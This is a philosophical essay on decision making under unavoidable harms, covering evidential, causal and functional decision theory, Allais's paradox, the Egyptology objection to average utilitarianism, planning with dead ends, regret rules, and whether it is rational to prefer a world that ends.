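Defenders of evidential theory can point out that, across many valleys, people who perform the rite are much more likely to survive, and that the comet agent knows this when she chooses. She expects to be worse off if she learns that she has followed causal theory's advice. It seems strange to call an option rational when choosing it is evidence of a worse outcome.

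Causal theorists reply that most of those who performed the rite lived under harmless comets anyway, and that every one of them would have been 20 units better off without it. This seems right, but some of the puzzle remains. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that if an act's utility measures how strongly the agent desires to perform it, evidential theory amounts to the advice to do what you most desire. That advice sounds hard to reject, but the textbook goes on to challenge it. The rite suggests one reason to challenge it, because a person can have no reason to perform the rite and still want to learn that she is the kind of person who performs it.

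A second defence, associated with the philosopher Ellery Eells, is that evidential theory does not really recommend the rite. The astronomer's result could influence the agent's choice only through her fondness for the rite. Once she notices whether she is fond of it, she already has all the evidence her choice could give her. The probability of survival is then the same whether or not she performs the rite, so the 32 units disappear and she should skip it on both theories. This defence works if she knows her own inclinations well, but it does not help with XOR Blackmail, where the letter connects the termites to what the woman actually does, whatever her inclinations were.

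The two theories differ about what to do only in unusual cases. If an agent's act is linked to the comet only by its effect on the comet, P(s | a) and P(s | do(a)) are equal. An ordinary rocket or research programme is therefore worth the same on either theory.

### Death in Damascus

Causal theory has its own problem when an agent's choice is evidence about what her options would cause. In the best-known case, which Gibbard and Harper introduced, a traveller in Damascus meets Death, who says he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already decided where to go by predicting her choice, and his predictions are always right. If they are in the same city tomorrow, she will die. *Death in Damascus*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explains that Death has foreseen that her decision will take her to a city where she will have a fatal accident.

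Levinstein and Soares suppose that the traveller values her life at $1,000 and that fleeing costs $1. If she is 90% confident that she will stay, she is also 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 by causal theory's formula, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 1 = 899, so she should flee. But as she becomes confident that she will flee, she also becomes confident that Death is waiting in Aleppo, and staying becomes worth more, so whichever option she settles on, the other is better by the theory's formula.

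James Joyce proposes that she should not act on the first calculation. Each calculation gives her new evidence about what she will do, and so about where Death is, and she should keep revising her probabilities until the evidence runs out. If x is her probability of staying, that happens when

1,000(1 − x) = 1,000x − 1,

which gives x = 0.5005. She is then indifferent, and Joyce says that she may do either. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar account, thinks that the theory tells her only what to believe at the end of her deliberation, without telling her what to do.

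Levinstein and Soares object that a traveller who follows Joyce will sometimes pay a dollar to flee to Aleppo, although she is certain to die there. On the causal reading, she would have lived if she had stayed in Damascus. But she knew before leaving that if she stayed and died in Damascus, it would be equally true that she would have lived if she had gone to Aleppo.

They think that a variant by Arif Ahmed is even worse for causal theory. Fleeing is now free, but a merchant offers to sell the traveller a coin for $1. If she lets the coin decide where she goes, Death can do no better than guess. The coin raises her chance of survival from zero to one half, which is worth $500 to her, far more than the price. But by causal theory's formula, buying the coin is worth only $499, whereas at least one of staying and fleeing is always worth $500 or more, because the probabilities that Death is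 in Damascus and that he is in Aleppo add up to 1, so one of them must be at least one half. Under causal theory, she should therefore not buy the coin, even though she is certain to die without it.

Levinstein and Soares propose functional decision theory, in which the agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure produced a given act as its output, rather than what would happen if she performed the act. An accurate predictor must somehow track that procedure, just as two calculators running the same program must give the same answer. So if the traveller's procedure had the output "flee", Death would be in Aleppo, and she would die after spending a dollar to get there. If it had the output "stay", she would die without spending the dollar. She should therefore stay, and if someone offers her the unpredictable coin, she should buy it.

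Evidential theory implies the same choices in both cases, but the two theories differ on XOR Blackmail. Whether the house has termites does not depend on anyone's decision procedure, so under functional theory the woman should not pay. For the same reason, the comet agent should skip the rite. Levinstein and Soares make a similar point about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor looks only at people's eye colour. The prediction may be a good guide to what people do, but it does not depend on how they decide, so the agent should take both boxes. The comet agent's astronomer is like that predictor. If he had instead deflected the comet because he foresaw that she would decide to perform the rite, then under functional theory she should perform it.

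The theory requires an account of what would follow if a procedure had an output different from its actual one. If the procedure is a mathematical function, this means supposing something mathematically impossible, like 7 being even. Levinstein and Soares admit that nobody has a full theory of such suppositions, though they think the answers are clear in their own examples.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a related paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Schwarz regards this as a serious gap. When mathematicians suppose something impossible, they are willing to derive any consequence from it, including contradictions. If the traveller reasoned that way, she could conclude that if her procedure output "flee", Death would be in Aleppo and also would not be. Schwarz suggests she could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who flees, which is at least possible.

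Schwarz has a second objection, which this repair would not answer. Imagine someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who knows that nobody will ever blackmail him again. Functional theory tells him to refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who refuse. Schwarz thinks this is absurd because the blackmail has already happened, so the theory is in effect telling the man to accept ruin in order to prevent something he can no longer prevent. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. He also doubts that functional agents do better overall, because the answer depends on what we measure. They face blackmail less often, but when they do, they end up much worse off than people who pay.

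The traveller can keep her dollar without settling this dispute, because evidential theory also recommends staying and Joyce's version of causal theory at least permits it. Whether her death is unavoidable is still in dispute. Her death is certain, because she knows Death is never wrong. But on the causal reading it is avoidable, because one of the two cities is safe and nothing stops her from being there. On the functional reading, she would die whichever city she chose, so a ticket to Aleppo is worth no more to her than the rite is to the comet agent.

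## When an unavoidable harm changes the ranking of options

It seems that an agent can ignore a harm that will occur whichever option she chooses. The comet agent can ignore the impact when she decides how to spend her remaining years, because she loses 80 units from it whether those years are good or bad.

The same is true whenever the utility of an outcome is the sum of a part that depends on the act and a part that depends on the harm. Let v(A) be what act A contributes and h what the harm takes away. If the harm has a probability p that no option changes, then

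EU(A) = v(A) − p × h.

Since p × h is the same for every option, the agent can rank her options by v alone, which makes the ranking separable. This argument assumes that she maximizes expected utility, that her utilities add in this way, and that h is finite. If any of these assumptions fails, an unavoidable harm can change what she should do.

### The sure-thing principle

Savage's theory includes a related axiom, the sure-thing principle. Suppose two acts, f and g, have different outcomes if an event E happens but the same outcome, Z, if it doesn't. Savage held that the choice between f and g should not depend on what Z is.

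| | E happens | E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

If the agent likes g at least as much as f, she must also like g′ at least as much as f′. Even if Z is a pleasant afternoon and W is the end of the world, neither gives her a reason to choose one act over the other.

In the 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate this principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random.

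| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Offered L1 or L2, many people choose L2, because a slightly bigger prize isn't worth the risk of losing a certain $2,400. Offered L3 or L4, many of the same people choose L3, because they will probably win nothing anyway and one more losing ticket hardly seems to matter. But L1 and L2 pay the same on tickets 35 to 100, and so do L3 and L4. If we cover that column, L1 looks exactly like L3 and L2 exactly like L4. No utilities can produce both choices, because

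EU(L2) − EU(L1) = 0.34u($2,400) − 0.33u($2,500) − 0.01u($0) = EU(L4) − EU(L3),

and the same number cannot be both positive and negative.

We can read the last column as an unavoidable harm. Suppose that in the second pair, tickets 35 to 100 stand for a comet that would make all money worthless. Someone with Allais's preferences takes the safe prize when there is no comet, but gambles when there is a 66% chance of one. The comet changes her choice even though she can't affect it and it would leave her with nothing whichever option she chose.

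This version also suggests why Savage's principle is attractive. Suppose she has chosen L3 and then learns that the comet will miss. She now has a 1 in 34 chance of winning nothing, whereas L4 would have given her $2,400 for certain. If certainty matters to her as much as her first choice suggests, she will wish she had taken L4. If she learns instead that the comet will hit, she won't care which she took. So she chose L3 even though she wouldn't prefer it after learning whether the comet will hit or miss.

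John Broome suggests one defense of Allais's preferences, which is to describe the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed $2,400 may bring a regret that winning nothing in the second pair does not. If so, these are different outcomes, and people who make both choices have not violated the principle. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same move could excuse any violation, which is the difficulty raised by the example of Maurice and his holidays.

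Lara Buchak leaves the outcomes alone and changes the way of combining them. Her theory starts with the worst outcome of a gamble and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For an agent who dislikes risk, r might turn each probability p into p to the power 1.25. If her utility is simply money, the lotteries then score

L1 = 0 + r(0.99) × 2,400 + r(0.33) × 100 ≈ 2,395

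L2 = 2,400

L3 = 0 + r(0.33) × 2,500 ≈ 625

L4 = 0 + r(0.34) × 2,400 ≈ 623.

She prefers L2 to L1 and L3 to L4, as many people do.

Even this agent ignores a harm that takes h from every possible outcome. The harm lowers the worst outcome by h and leaves the improvements above it unchanged, so the value of every option falls by h. She responds to an unavoidable harm only when it might not happen, because it then changes how her good and bad outcomes are spread.

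### A harm that spoils one of the options

An agent who maximizes expected utility, and so obeys Savage's principle, can still have good reason to change her plans. Suppose the comet agent can either plant an orchard that takes decades to bear fruit or spend the same time on a short pleasure.

| | World survives | World ends |
|---|---|---|
| Long project | 30 | 0 |
| Short pleasure | 10 | 10 |

The project is worth 30(1 − p) and the pleasure is worth 10, so the project is better when the probability of impact is below two thirds. If she is certain of survival, the project is 20 units ahead, and if she is certain of the impact, it is 10 units behind. The sure-thing principle doesn't apply, because her options have different outcomes if the world ends. Both include the impact, but only one also gives her the pleasure.

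How much the planter minds the end of the world shouldn't affect whether she keeps planting, because neither option affects the comet. A misanthrope who cares as much about orchards should stop at the same point. So someone who abandons a long project on hearing about the comet isn't necessarily in despair about the world, and may have stopped only because the project would produce nothing before the comet hits.

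Certainty that the world will end does not always favour short pleasures. If the agent would enjoy the planting itself, and this adds 12 units either way, the project is worth 42 units if the world survives and 12 if it ends. It beats the pleasure in both cases. Some things also become more worth doing when time is short, such as making peace with a brother she has avoided for years.

A harm that interacts with the options in this way is worth knowing about even if nobody can prevent it. At p = 0.5 the orchard is worth 15, so the agent would choose it. If an astronomer could first tell her whether the comet will hit, she would plant the orchard if it will miss and take the pleasure if it will hit. Her prospects would then be worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20, so the information is worth 5 units. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who updates her beliefs in the standard way should always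 seek free evidence that may bear on her decision. But if she is only choosing between good and bad years, the astronomer's answer would not help her decide, because she will choose good years whether or not the comet will hit.

### The welfare of the ancient Egyptians

Some moral theories imply that a harm can affect what we should do even if it is long past and happened to strangers. The best-known example, average utilitarianism, holds that an outcome is better if the average welfare of everyone who ever lives is higher.

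Suppose only twenty people have ever lived, ten ancient Egyptians and ten people alive now who each have a welfare of 5. A couple could have a child with a welfare of 6 without making anyone else worse off.

| Welfare of each Egyptian | Average without the child | Average with the child |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 106/21 ≈ 5.05 |
| 9 | 7 | 146/21 ≈ 6.95 |

Having the child makes things better if the Egyptians had a welfare of 5, but worse if they had a welfare of 9. So a plague that ruined the Egyptians' lives thousands of years ago could mean that the couple makes things better by having a child today. Total utilitarianism doesn't imply this, because it adds up welfare instead of averaging it, and the child adds 6 to the total whatever happened in Egypt.

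McMahan first raised this objection in *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), using people in the Stone Age as the example. It is called the Egyptology objection because, in Derek Parfit's later version, the view it targets implies that a couple deciding whether to have children should first research ancient Egypt.

Average utilitarians have a reason to count the dead, because if only the survivors count, killing anyone with below-average welfare raises the average. Counting everyone who ever lives keeps the victim in the average, so killing him usually lowers it by cutting short a life worth living.

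McMahan shows that if we average only over people whose welfare we know about, the ranking of options depends on how much history we know. Suppose we know of 10,000 living people, each with a welfare of 1, and can add either 100,000 people with a welfare of 5 or 1,000 people with a welfare of 50. The larger group would bring the average to 4.64 and the smaller group to 5.45, so on this view we should add the smaller one. Then historians find reliable records of a million people from the recent past, all with a welfare of 1. The average would now be 1.36 with the larger group and 1.05 with the smaller, so we should add the larger group instead.

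An average utilitarian can accept all this. *Ex Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (2023) mentions the reply that the Egyptians' welfare is morally relevant, so it is no drawback for a theory to be sensitive to it. The reply is consistent, but it restates the view that critics find incredible without giving a new reason to believe it.

Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, defends a more limited dependence. He would average the lifetime welfare of people born in the same period, such as a year, and then add up the averages. Whether a child born today makes things better then depends on the other children born this year, but not on the Egyptians. Grill finds this hard to accept for people who already exist, since it seems wrong that helping someone should matter less because the population is larger than we thought. He finds it more plausible for future people. If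 we set up a trust fund for somebody who will be born in 2207, and then discover that twice as many people will be born that year as we expected, he thinks it reasonable to say the benefit is worth half as much.

Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) reply in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that being born at about the same time is not enough to make one life relevant to another. They imagine an ancient Mesoamerican woman deciding whether to have a child. She could never have met or heard of the Egyptians of her day, and their welfare seems no more relevant to her decision than to ours. They also show that adding up averages can favour a change that makes everyone worse off.

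| | First period | Second period | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | j has 21, k has 31 (average 26) | i has 11 | 37 |
| Outcome B | k has 30 | i has 10, j has 20 (average 15) | 45 |

The same three people exist in both outcomes, and each has one unit less in B. But j is born later in B, which raises the average in both periods, because j is worse off than k but better off than i. This seems a decisive objection to Grill's formula, though not to the idea that other people's lives can matter.

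Tarsney and colleagues allow that some unaffected lives may matter. Perhaps it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be barely worth living if everyone else in her community would be far better off. If so, an unavoidable harm to the community could make it acceptable to have the child, because there would be less inequality. Whether or not this is right, it isn't absurd in the way that consulting Egyptologists is, because the child would live among these people. It seems better to ask what relationship the child would have to the other people than when they were born.

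Full separability has a drawback too. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) discusses the view that a tiny chance of an enormous amount of value can be better than a modest amount for certain. Many people find this view fanatical, but Wilkinson argues that rejecting it leads to severe problems, including rankings that depend on remote, unaffected events such as those in ancient Egypt.

It is easy to see how this can happen if we avoid fanaticism by putting a ceiling on value. Suppose a world that contains an amount x of good has a value of x/(x + 100), which never reaches 1. With nothing else in the world, a certain gain of 10 has a value of 10/110, or 0.091, and a 10% chance of gaining 500 has a value of 0.1 × 500/600, or 0.083. The certain gain is better. But if the Egyptians had already enjoyed 1,000 units of good, the values would be

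certain gain: 1,010/1,110 ≈ 0.910

gamble: 0.9 × 1,000/1,100 + 0.1 × 1,500/1,600 ≈ 0.912,

and the gamble would be better. The larger the amount of good that already exists, the closer the agent is to the ceiling, and the less the formula penalizes risk. A theory can therefore face its own Egyptology objection without averaging anything.

### Infinite penalties

Some people would put no limit at all on how bad the end of the world is. It is tempting to express this by giving it a utility of minus infinity, but then an agent who cannot rule out the end of the world can no longer rank her options. Recall the rocket that cuts the probability of impact from 0.9 to 0.1. If survival is worth 90, the expected utilities are

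launch: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−∞) = −∞

do not launch: 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × (−∞) = −∞.

The options tie, even though one makes the impact nine times as likely. By trying to express how much she cared about the end of the world, the agent has lost any reason to make it less likely. She also can't rank any other options that each leave some chance of impact.

An infinite penalty conflicts with the continuity axiom of standard expected utility theory. Under this axiom, any bad outcome has some probability small enough to be worth risking for a modest gain. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and so accept a tiny chance that a car will kill them.

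Part of the trouble comes from using ∞, because a tenth of infinity is still infinity. In *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, Lehmann uses numbers that are larger than every ordinary number but still obey the usual rules of arithmetic. If K is such a number, a 10% chance of losing K is better than a 90% chance of losing it, so the agent should launch the rocket.

Lehmann's main example of an infinite utility involves a patient who will die within weeks unless he has an operation. The operation may give him a long and happy life or kill him at once. If a long life is infinitely better than a few weeks, he should have the operation however small its chance of success. Lehmann claims only that someone who thinks this way is not automatically irrational, not that everyone should think this way.

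Lehmann also proposes that agents ignore differences that are infinitely small compared with the amounts at stake. For example, someone might be indifferent between two lotteries with the same chance of a week in Hawaii, even if one offers the losers a free magazine. He notes that adding a constant to every utility can then change the ranking. Suppose the comet is certain to hit and the agent counts the impact as an infinitely large loss, K. Good years are now worth 20 − K and bad years −K. The difference of 20 is infinitely small compared with K, so she should be indifferent between good and bad years.

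However, this depends on where she sets zero. She could equally describe survival as a gain of K and the impact as no gain. Good years before the impact would then be worth 20 and bad years 0, and she should prefer the good ones. Moving the zero has no effect on her choices in ordinary expected utility theory, but under Lehmann's rule it determines whether the end of the world makes the rest of her life unimportant.

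She can avoid this problem with a *lexical* ranking, in which she first compares options by the probability of the impact and uses other differences only to break ties. She would launch the rocket, because it makes the impact less likely. If nothing she can do changes the probability, all her options tie on the first comparison, and she should choose good years on the second.

### Planning with unavoidable dead ends

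Researchers who write planning software faced the same problem. They often model a task as a Markov decision process, a set of states in which each action has a cost and may lead to any of several states with known probabilities. In one common type of problem, the planner looks for the policy (a rule that assigns an action to every state) that reaches a goal at the lowest expected cost. Standard methods assume that at least one policy is certain to reach the goal.

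Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) dropped this assumption in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*. They studied problems in which every policy risks ending up in a dead end, a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. They give the example of climbing Mount Everest. If a fatal accident has an infinite cost, every plan has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to choose a careful route over a reckless one.

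They proposed two solutions. The planner can assign a finite penalty D to a dead end, which suits failures that can be given a finite cost. In their example, someone with a ticket to a concert in another city can take a private jet or a cheap flight with a connection she might miss. Missing the concert would cost her only the price of the ticket, so she should take the cheap flight. For disasters that can't be given a finite cost, such as death on Everest, the planner can instead maximize the probability of reaching the goal and use cost only to choose between policies with the same probability.

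The finite penalty needs some care. Suppose an action has a tiny probability ε of reaching the goal, otherwise leads to a dead end, and costs ε(D + 1). Its total expected cost is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε,

which is worse than being in a dead end already, even though it offers some hope. Raising D doesn't help, because the total always exceeds D by ε. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and pay D whenever going on would cost at least that much.

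They also give an example with two routes. The risky route costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, and the safe route costs 3 and always reaches it. The planner's choice depends on D.

| Penalty D | Risky route | Safe route | Giving up | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | give up |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | risky |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | risky or safe |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 10 | safe |

At D = 4 the routes tie, although one fails half the time and the other never fails. With a finite penalty, the chance of failure affects the planner's choice only through expected cost, so whoever sets the penalty has to decide how bad failure is. A planner that maximizes the probability of success before considering cost takes the safe route without needing a penalty.

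Kolobov and colleagues prove that the two methods agree once D is above some threshold, which is 4 in this example. They knew of no principled way to find the threshold in advance, but a penalty of 500 was high enough in all their test problems. The finite method also ran at least ten times faster.

The threshold can be very high, which shows the drawback of a lexical ranking. Suppose one route succeeds with probability 0.990 and has a cost of 1, while another succeeds with probability 0.991 and has a cost of 1,001. A planner that puts success first would choose the second route, adding 1,000 to the cost of every attempt for one more success per thousand attempts. A planner with a finite penalty for dead ends would choose it only if that penalty exceeded 1,000,000. With a smaller improvement in the probability of success, the threshold would be higher still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy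 notes a similar difficulty for absolute moral prohibitions. If avoiding the death of an innocent person comes before everything else, it is hard to justify driving to work, because almost any act has some chance of killing someone.

Neither of the 2012 methods guides an agent who is certain to fail. With a finite penalty, the agent incurs the penalty D and the process stops. With success first, the planner breaks ties using only the costs of runs that reach the goal, and if no policy can reach it, every policy has a cost of zero by definition. A climber who was certain to die would then have no reason to prefer a painless death to a painful one, and the comet agent would have no reason to prefer good years to bad ones. A lexical ranking can avoid this problem if its tie-breaker counts what happens in failure as well as in success. In 2017, Felipe Trevizan, Florent Teichteil-Königsbuch and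 Sylvie Thiébaux proposed a criterion that includes the cost of reaching dead ends.

### Worst-case loss and regret

An agent who has no idea how likely a harm is cannot use any of these methods. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule that needs no probabilities, which is to choose the act whose worst possible loss is smallest. In a 1951 paper on Wald's work, Savage suggested measuring each loss from the smallest loss that was possible in the same state. Decision theorists now call this difference *regret*:

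regret(a, s) = loss(a, s) − smallest loss any available act has in s.

The two rules can disagree. In the following example, the agent loses at least 100 in state 1 whatever she does.

| | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 | Worst loss | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 101 | 0 | 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 100 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Wald's rule picks b, because its worst loss is 100 instead of 101. But while b's loss is one unit smaller in the bad state, it is 90 units larger in the good one. Minimizing the worst regret picks a, because a is never more than one unit worse than the best she could have done.

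Wald's rule picks b only because of the unavoidable loss in state 1. If that loss were 50 units smaller, a would lose 51 and b would lose 50 there. The worst loss would then be 51 for a and 90 for b, and the rule would pick a. Regret would not change, because it is an act's loss minus the smallest loss in the same state, and adding any amount c to every act's loss in that state raises both by c. So an agent who minimizes regret ignores a harm she cannot avoid, even if it occurs in only some states.

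Both the regret rule and Wald's rule ignore probabilities, so each can pick the option with the higher expected loss. If state 1 has a probability of 0.999, the expected loss is about 100.9 for a and about 100 for b, but the regret rule still picks a. If the two states are equally likely, the expected loss is 50.5 for a and 95 for b, but Wald's rule still picks b.

The standard objection to regret is that it depends on which options are available. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised it in 1954. Suppose the agent gets a third option, c, which loses nothing in state 1 and 200 in state 2.

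| | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 101 | 0 | 101 |
| b | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| c | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The rule now picks b. She used to prefer a to b, and adding an option she doesn't take has reversed that preference.

The agent can be defended if she cares about falling short of what she might have achieved. Before c was available, she couldn't have avoided losing 100 in state 1, and now she could. So c changes what she is responsible for, much as turning down the mountains changed what staying at home meant to Maurice. But if she only wants to lose as little as possible, it is hard to see why c should matter, because a and b still lead to the same losses as before.

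Regret has proved useful in training artificial agents. In 2020, Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues studied how to generate practice tasks automatically, such as mazes for an agent to solve. A program rewarded for making the agent fail can build mazes with no way out, from which the agent learns nothing. They rewarded the maze builder for the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best possible score in a maze and the agent's own score. Since the best possible score is usually unknown, they estimated it by training a second agent on the same mazes. In a maze with no way out, both agents score zero, so the builder gets no reward. It gets the most reward for mazes that the second agent can solve and the first cannot yet.

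Regret can itself be unavoidable, however. Suppose an agent in a maze must turn left or right to find a hidden prize, but cannot see which way to go. The best choice in each maze would find the prize, but no policy can make that choice in every maze. In 2024, Michael Beukman and colleagues pointed out that a builder looking for the tasks with the highest regret may keep returning to ones like this, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and neglect others where it could still improve. They proposed a refinement in which the agent keeps reducing its regret in those other tasks without doing worse in the ones where it cannot improve.

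## Whether it is rational to prefer a world that is going to end

So far the comet agent has wanted the world to survive. Someone who says she prefers a world that is going to end could mean several things. She might like what happens before the end enough to prefer that world even though it ends. She might be a misanthrope who prefers it because it ends. Or she might have wanted the world to survive until she heard about the comet, and now want it to end because it will anyway. In this last case she has adjusted her desires to the facts, which raises separate questions.

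### Comparing worlds that all end

If physicists are right about the distant future, every world we could prefer will end, so preferring one that ends is less odd than it may sound. The philosopher Mark Johnston, writing in Boston Review, describes a universe whose particles eventually become too thinly spread for anything recognizably human to exist. Even if the comet misses, the world will still end much later, so the comet agent who prefers survival is preferring a late end to an early one.

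Some people conclude that such preferences are pointless:

1. Eventually there will be no people, and no record that there ever were any.
2. A universe in that condition contains nothing of value, so it scores zero.
3. Every possible future leads to that condition.
4. So every possible future comes to the same final tally, and it doesn't matter which one we get.

The mistake is in the word "tally". Let v(t) be the amount of good that exists at time t, and let T be the last moment. The first three steps show at most that v(T) = 0 in every world. But on the simplest view, the value of a whole history is the sum

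V = v(1) + v(2) + … + v(T),

and this can differ greatly between worlds that end in the same way.

| | Early | Middle | Late | Last moment | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Short and happy | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long and miserable | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | −30 |

Every car journey ends with the car standing still, but nobody infers that all journeys are the same length.

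The reply doesn't depend on adding up moments. Someone who cares more about progress than about totals, or more about the worst periods than the best, still considers more than the last moment. The conclusion requires that only the last moment counts, and then it would make no difference whether people spent the next thousand years in comfort or in agony. The loss of all records doesn't support the argument either, since a concert that everyone has forgotten still gave its audience pleasure. And if every future were equally good, there would be no reason to bring the end forward.

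### How much the present depends on a future

A better reason to worry about the end is that it might reduce the value of what comes before it. Scheffler (2012) explores this possibility in his lectures *The Afterlife*, which he later expanded into the book *Death and the Afterlife*. He uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death.

Scheffler asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would be indifferent, though they would not be there to experience it. He also thinks few would try to work out whether the destruction was good on balance, even though it would end torture and oppression as well as love and happiness. Most would feel what he calls "profound dismay". He takes this to show that we care about more than our own experiences, and that valuing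 something usually involves wanting it to last.

Part of the dismay would be for loved ones who died in the impact, and part for projects such as cancer research, which would lose their point for much the same reason as planting an orchard would. Scheffler's other case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, removes the violent deaths. Nobody has been born for more than twenty-five years, and everyone alive can expect a full life, but nobody will come after them. Scheffler agrees with James that people in this position would lose interest in much of what they used to value. Yet we already know that everyone now alive will die, and we don't treat that as a catastrophe. He concludes that, in some respects, the arrival of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival.

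His first claim about this dependence is psychological. He thinks people would stop caring about many things if they did not believe humanity had a future. His second claim is that they would have good reason to stop. To support the second claim, he imagines an all-powerful being who offers to restore our interest in life, either by giving humanity a future or by giving us a drug that makes us falsely believe it has one. We would not think these equally good, which suggests that we need the future itself as well as the belief.

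If Scheffler is right, the comet agent's utilities were too simple. Good years added 20 to her utility whether or not the world ended, but perhaps they should add only 5 if it is about to end. She would then give up less to have good years. She would still prefer them to bad years before the impact, unless the prospect of the end made the good years worthless.

In his review of Scheffler's book, Johnston objects to the comparison between strangers and ourselves. Something can be necessary for everything we value without mattering more than those things do. The Big Bang was necessary for all of them, and so is oxygen, but it would be absurd to say that either matters more to us than our friends do. Johnston offers another explanation of why the end of humanity seems so much worse than the death of everyone now alive. We learn to love people as mortals, so we have partly allowed for their deaths,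 but we don't think of our species as having a normal lifespan.

Johnston suggests a fairer test of whether strangers or friends matter more to us. Suppose you can rescue everyone you love from a prison that will be bombed in an hour, but humanity will end once they have died natural deaths. If you leave them to die, humanity will continue. This test is still not quite fair, because the strangers greatly outnumber your loved ones, so Johnston then imagines belonging to an infertile tribe that makes up half of humanity. He admits he does not know what he would choose. This is a good objection to the claim that strangers matter more to us than our friends, but people might still care less about their own lives if no strangers were going to live after them.

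Johnston also asks how soon the end must be to affect us. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. This is funny because the end is billions of years away, but his reaction would be reasonable if it were six months away.

Alvy would be right even now on a strict version of Scheffler's view, in which a generation's lives have value only if the next generation's do. The last generation has no successors, so its lives have no value. The lives of the generation before it then have no value either, and so on back to ours. The review compares this dependence to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's returns come from the people who join later.

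The problem disappears if the dependence is only partial. Suppose, to take some invented numbers, that a generation's lives are worth 10 in themselves plus half of what the next generation's are worth. The last generation's lives are then worth 10, the previous generation's 15, and those of the generation before that 17.5. With n generations still to come, the value is

20 − 10/2ⁿ.

A generation with ten successors loses about 0.01 because humanity will end, while the last generation loses 10. On this version, an imminent end would seriously damage people's lives, but a distant one would barely affect them, so Alvy should still do his homework.

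In *A good exit*, Handfield starts from the certainty that our species will die out and asks how it should do so. He argues that the main reasons to prolong its existence will come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but he expects these eventually to favour hastening the end, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason.

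### Preferring the end itself

On a Humean view, a person who wants the world to end need not be making any mistake in reasoning. David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He thought that reason concerns truth and falsehood, and that a passion can't be false because it doesn't represent anything. On his account, a passion can be called unreasonable only when it depends on a false belief, such as a belief in a danger that doesn't exist or in a means that won't work.

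Consistency conditions allow a man to prefer the end of the world to a scratch if this is his only preference, but they constrain him once he has others. If he would rather have a scratch than lose his hand, he must also prefer the end of the world to losing his hand. The same applies to gambles. Suppose he shaves every morning because he thinks a smooth chin is worth a 1% risk of a nick. If he would rather the world ended than be nicked, he should prefer a razor that never cuts him but has a 1% chance of destroying the world. Few people who claimed to have his preference would buy that razor.

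A misanthrope who likes the thought of an empty Earth would prefer a world that is going to end, and her preference need not be inconsistent. Criticizing her requires a stronger standard than consistency. Lara Buchak, for example, distinguishes attitudes that are rational from those that are also reasonable. Someone who doesn't mind pain as long as it occurs on a Tuesday might be rational in this sense without being reasonable.

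Someone who wants the world to end for a further reason is easier to argue with. If she wants it to end because that will stop all suffering, and she doesn't object to people surviving, she should prefer a world in which suffering stops and people live on. Her preference also depends on her beliefs about how much suffering the future holds, which could be false.

### Risk aversion and extinction

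A person could favour extinction while thinking that a long, happy future would be the best outcome of all. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that some aversion to risk could be enough to produce this preference in longtermists, who believe that our most urgent priority is to ensure that humanity has a long and good future.

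The argument uses Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, the theory that explained Allais's gamblers. Its risk function r, which adjusts the probabilities, increases continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If u(x) is the utility of outcome x, the value of an option is

REU = Σ [r(P(at least as good as x)) − r(P(better than x))] × u(x).

If r(p) = p, the expression in square brackets is the probability of x, and the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², bad outcomes get more weight than their probabilities and good outcomes get less.

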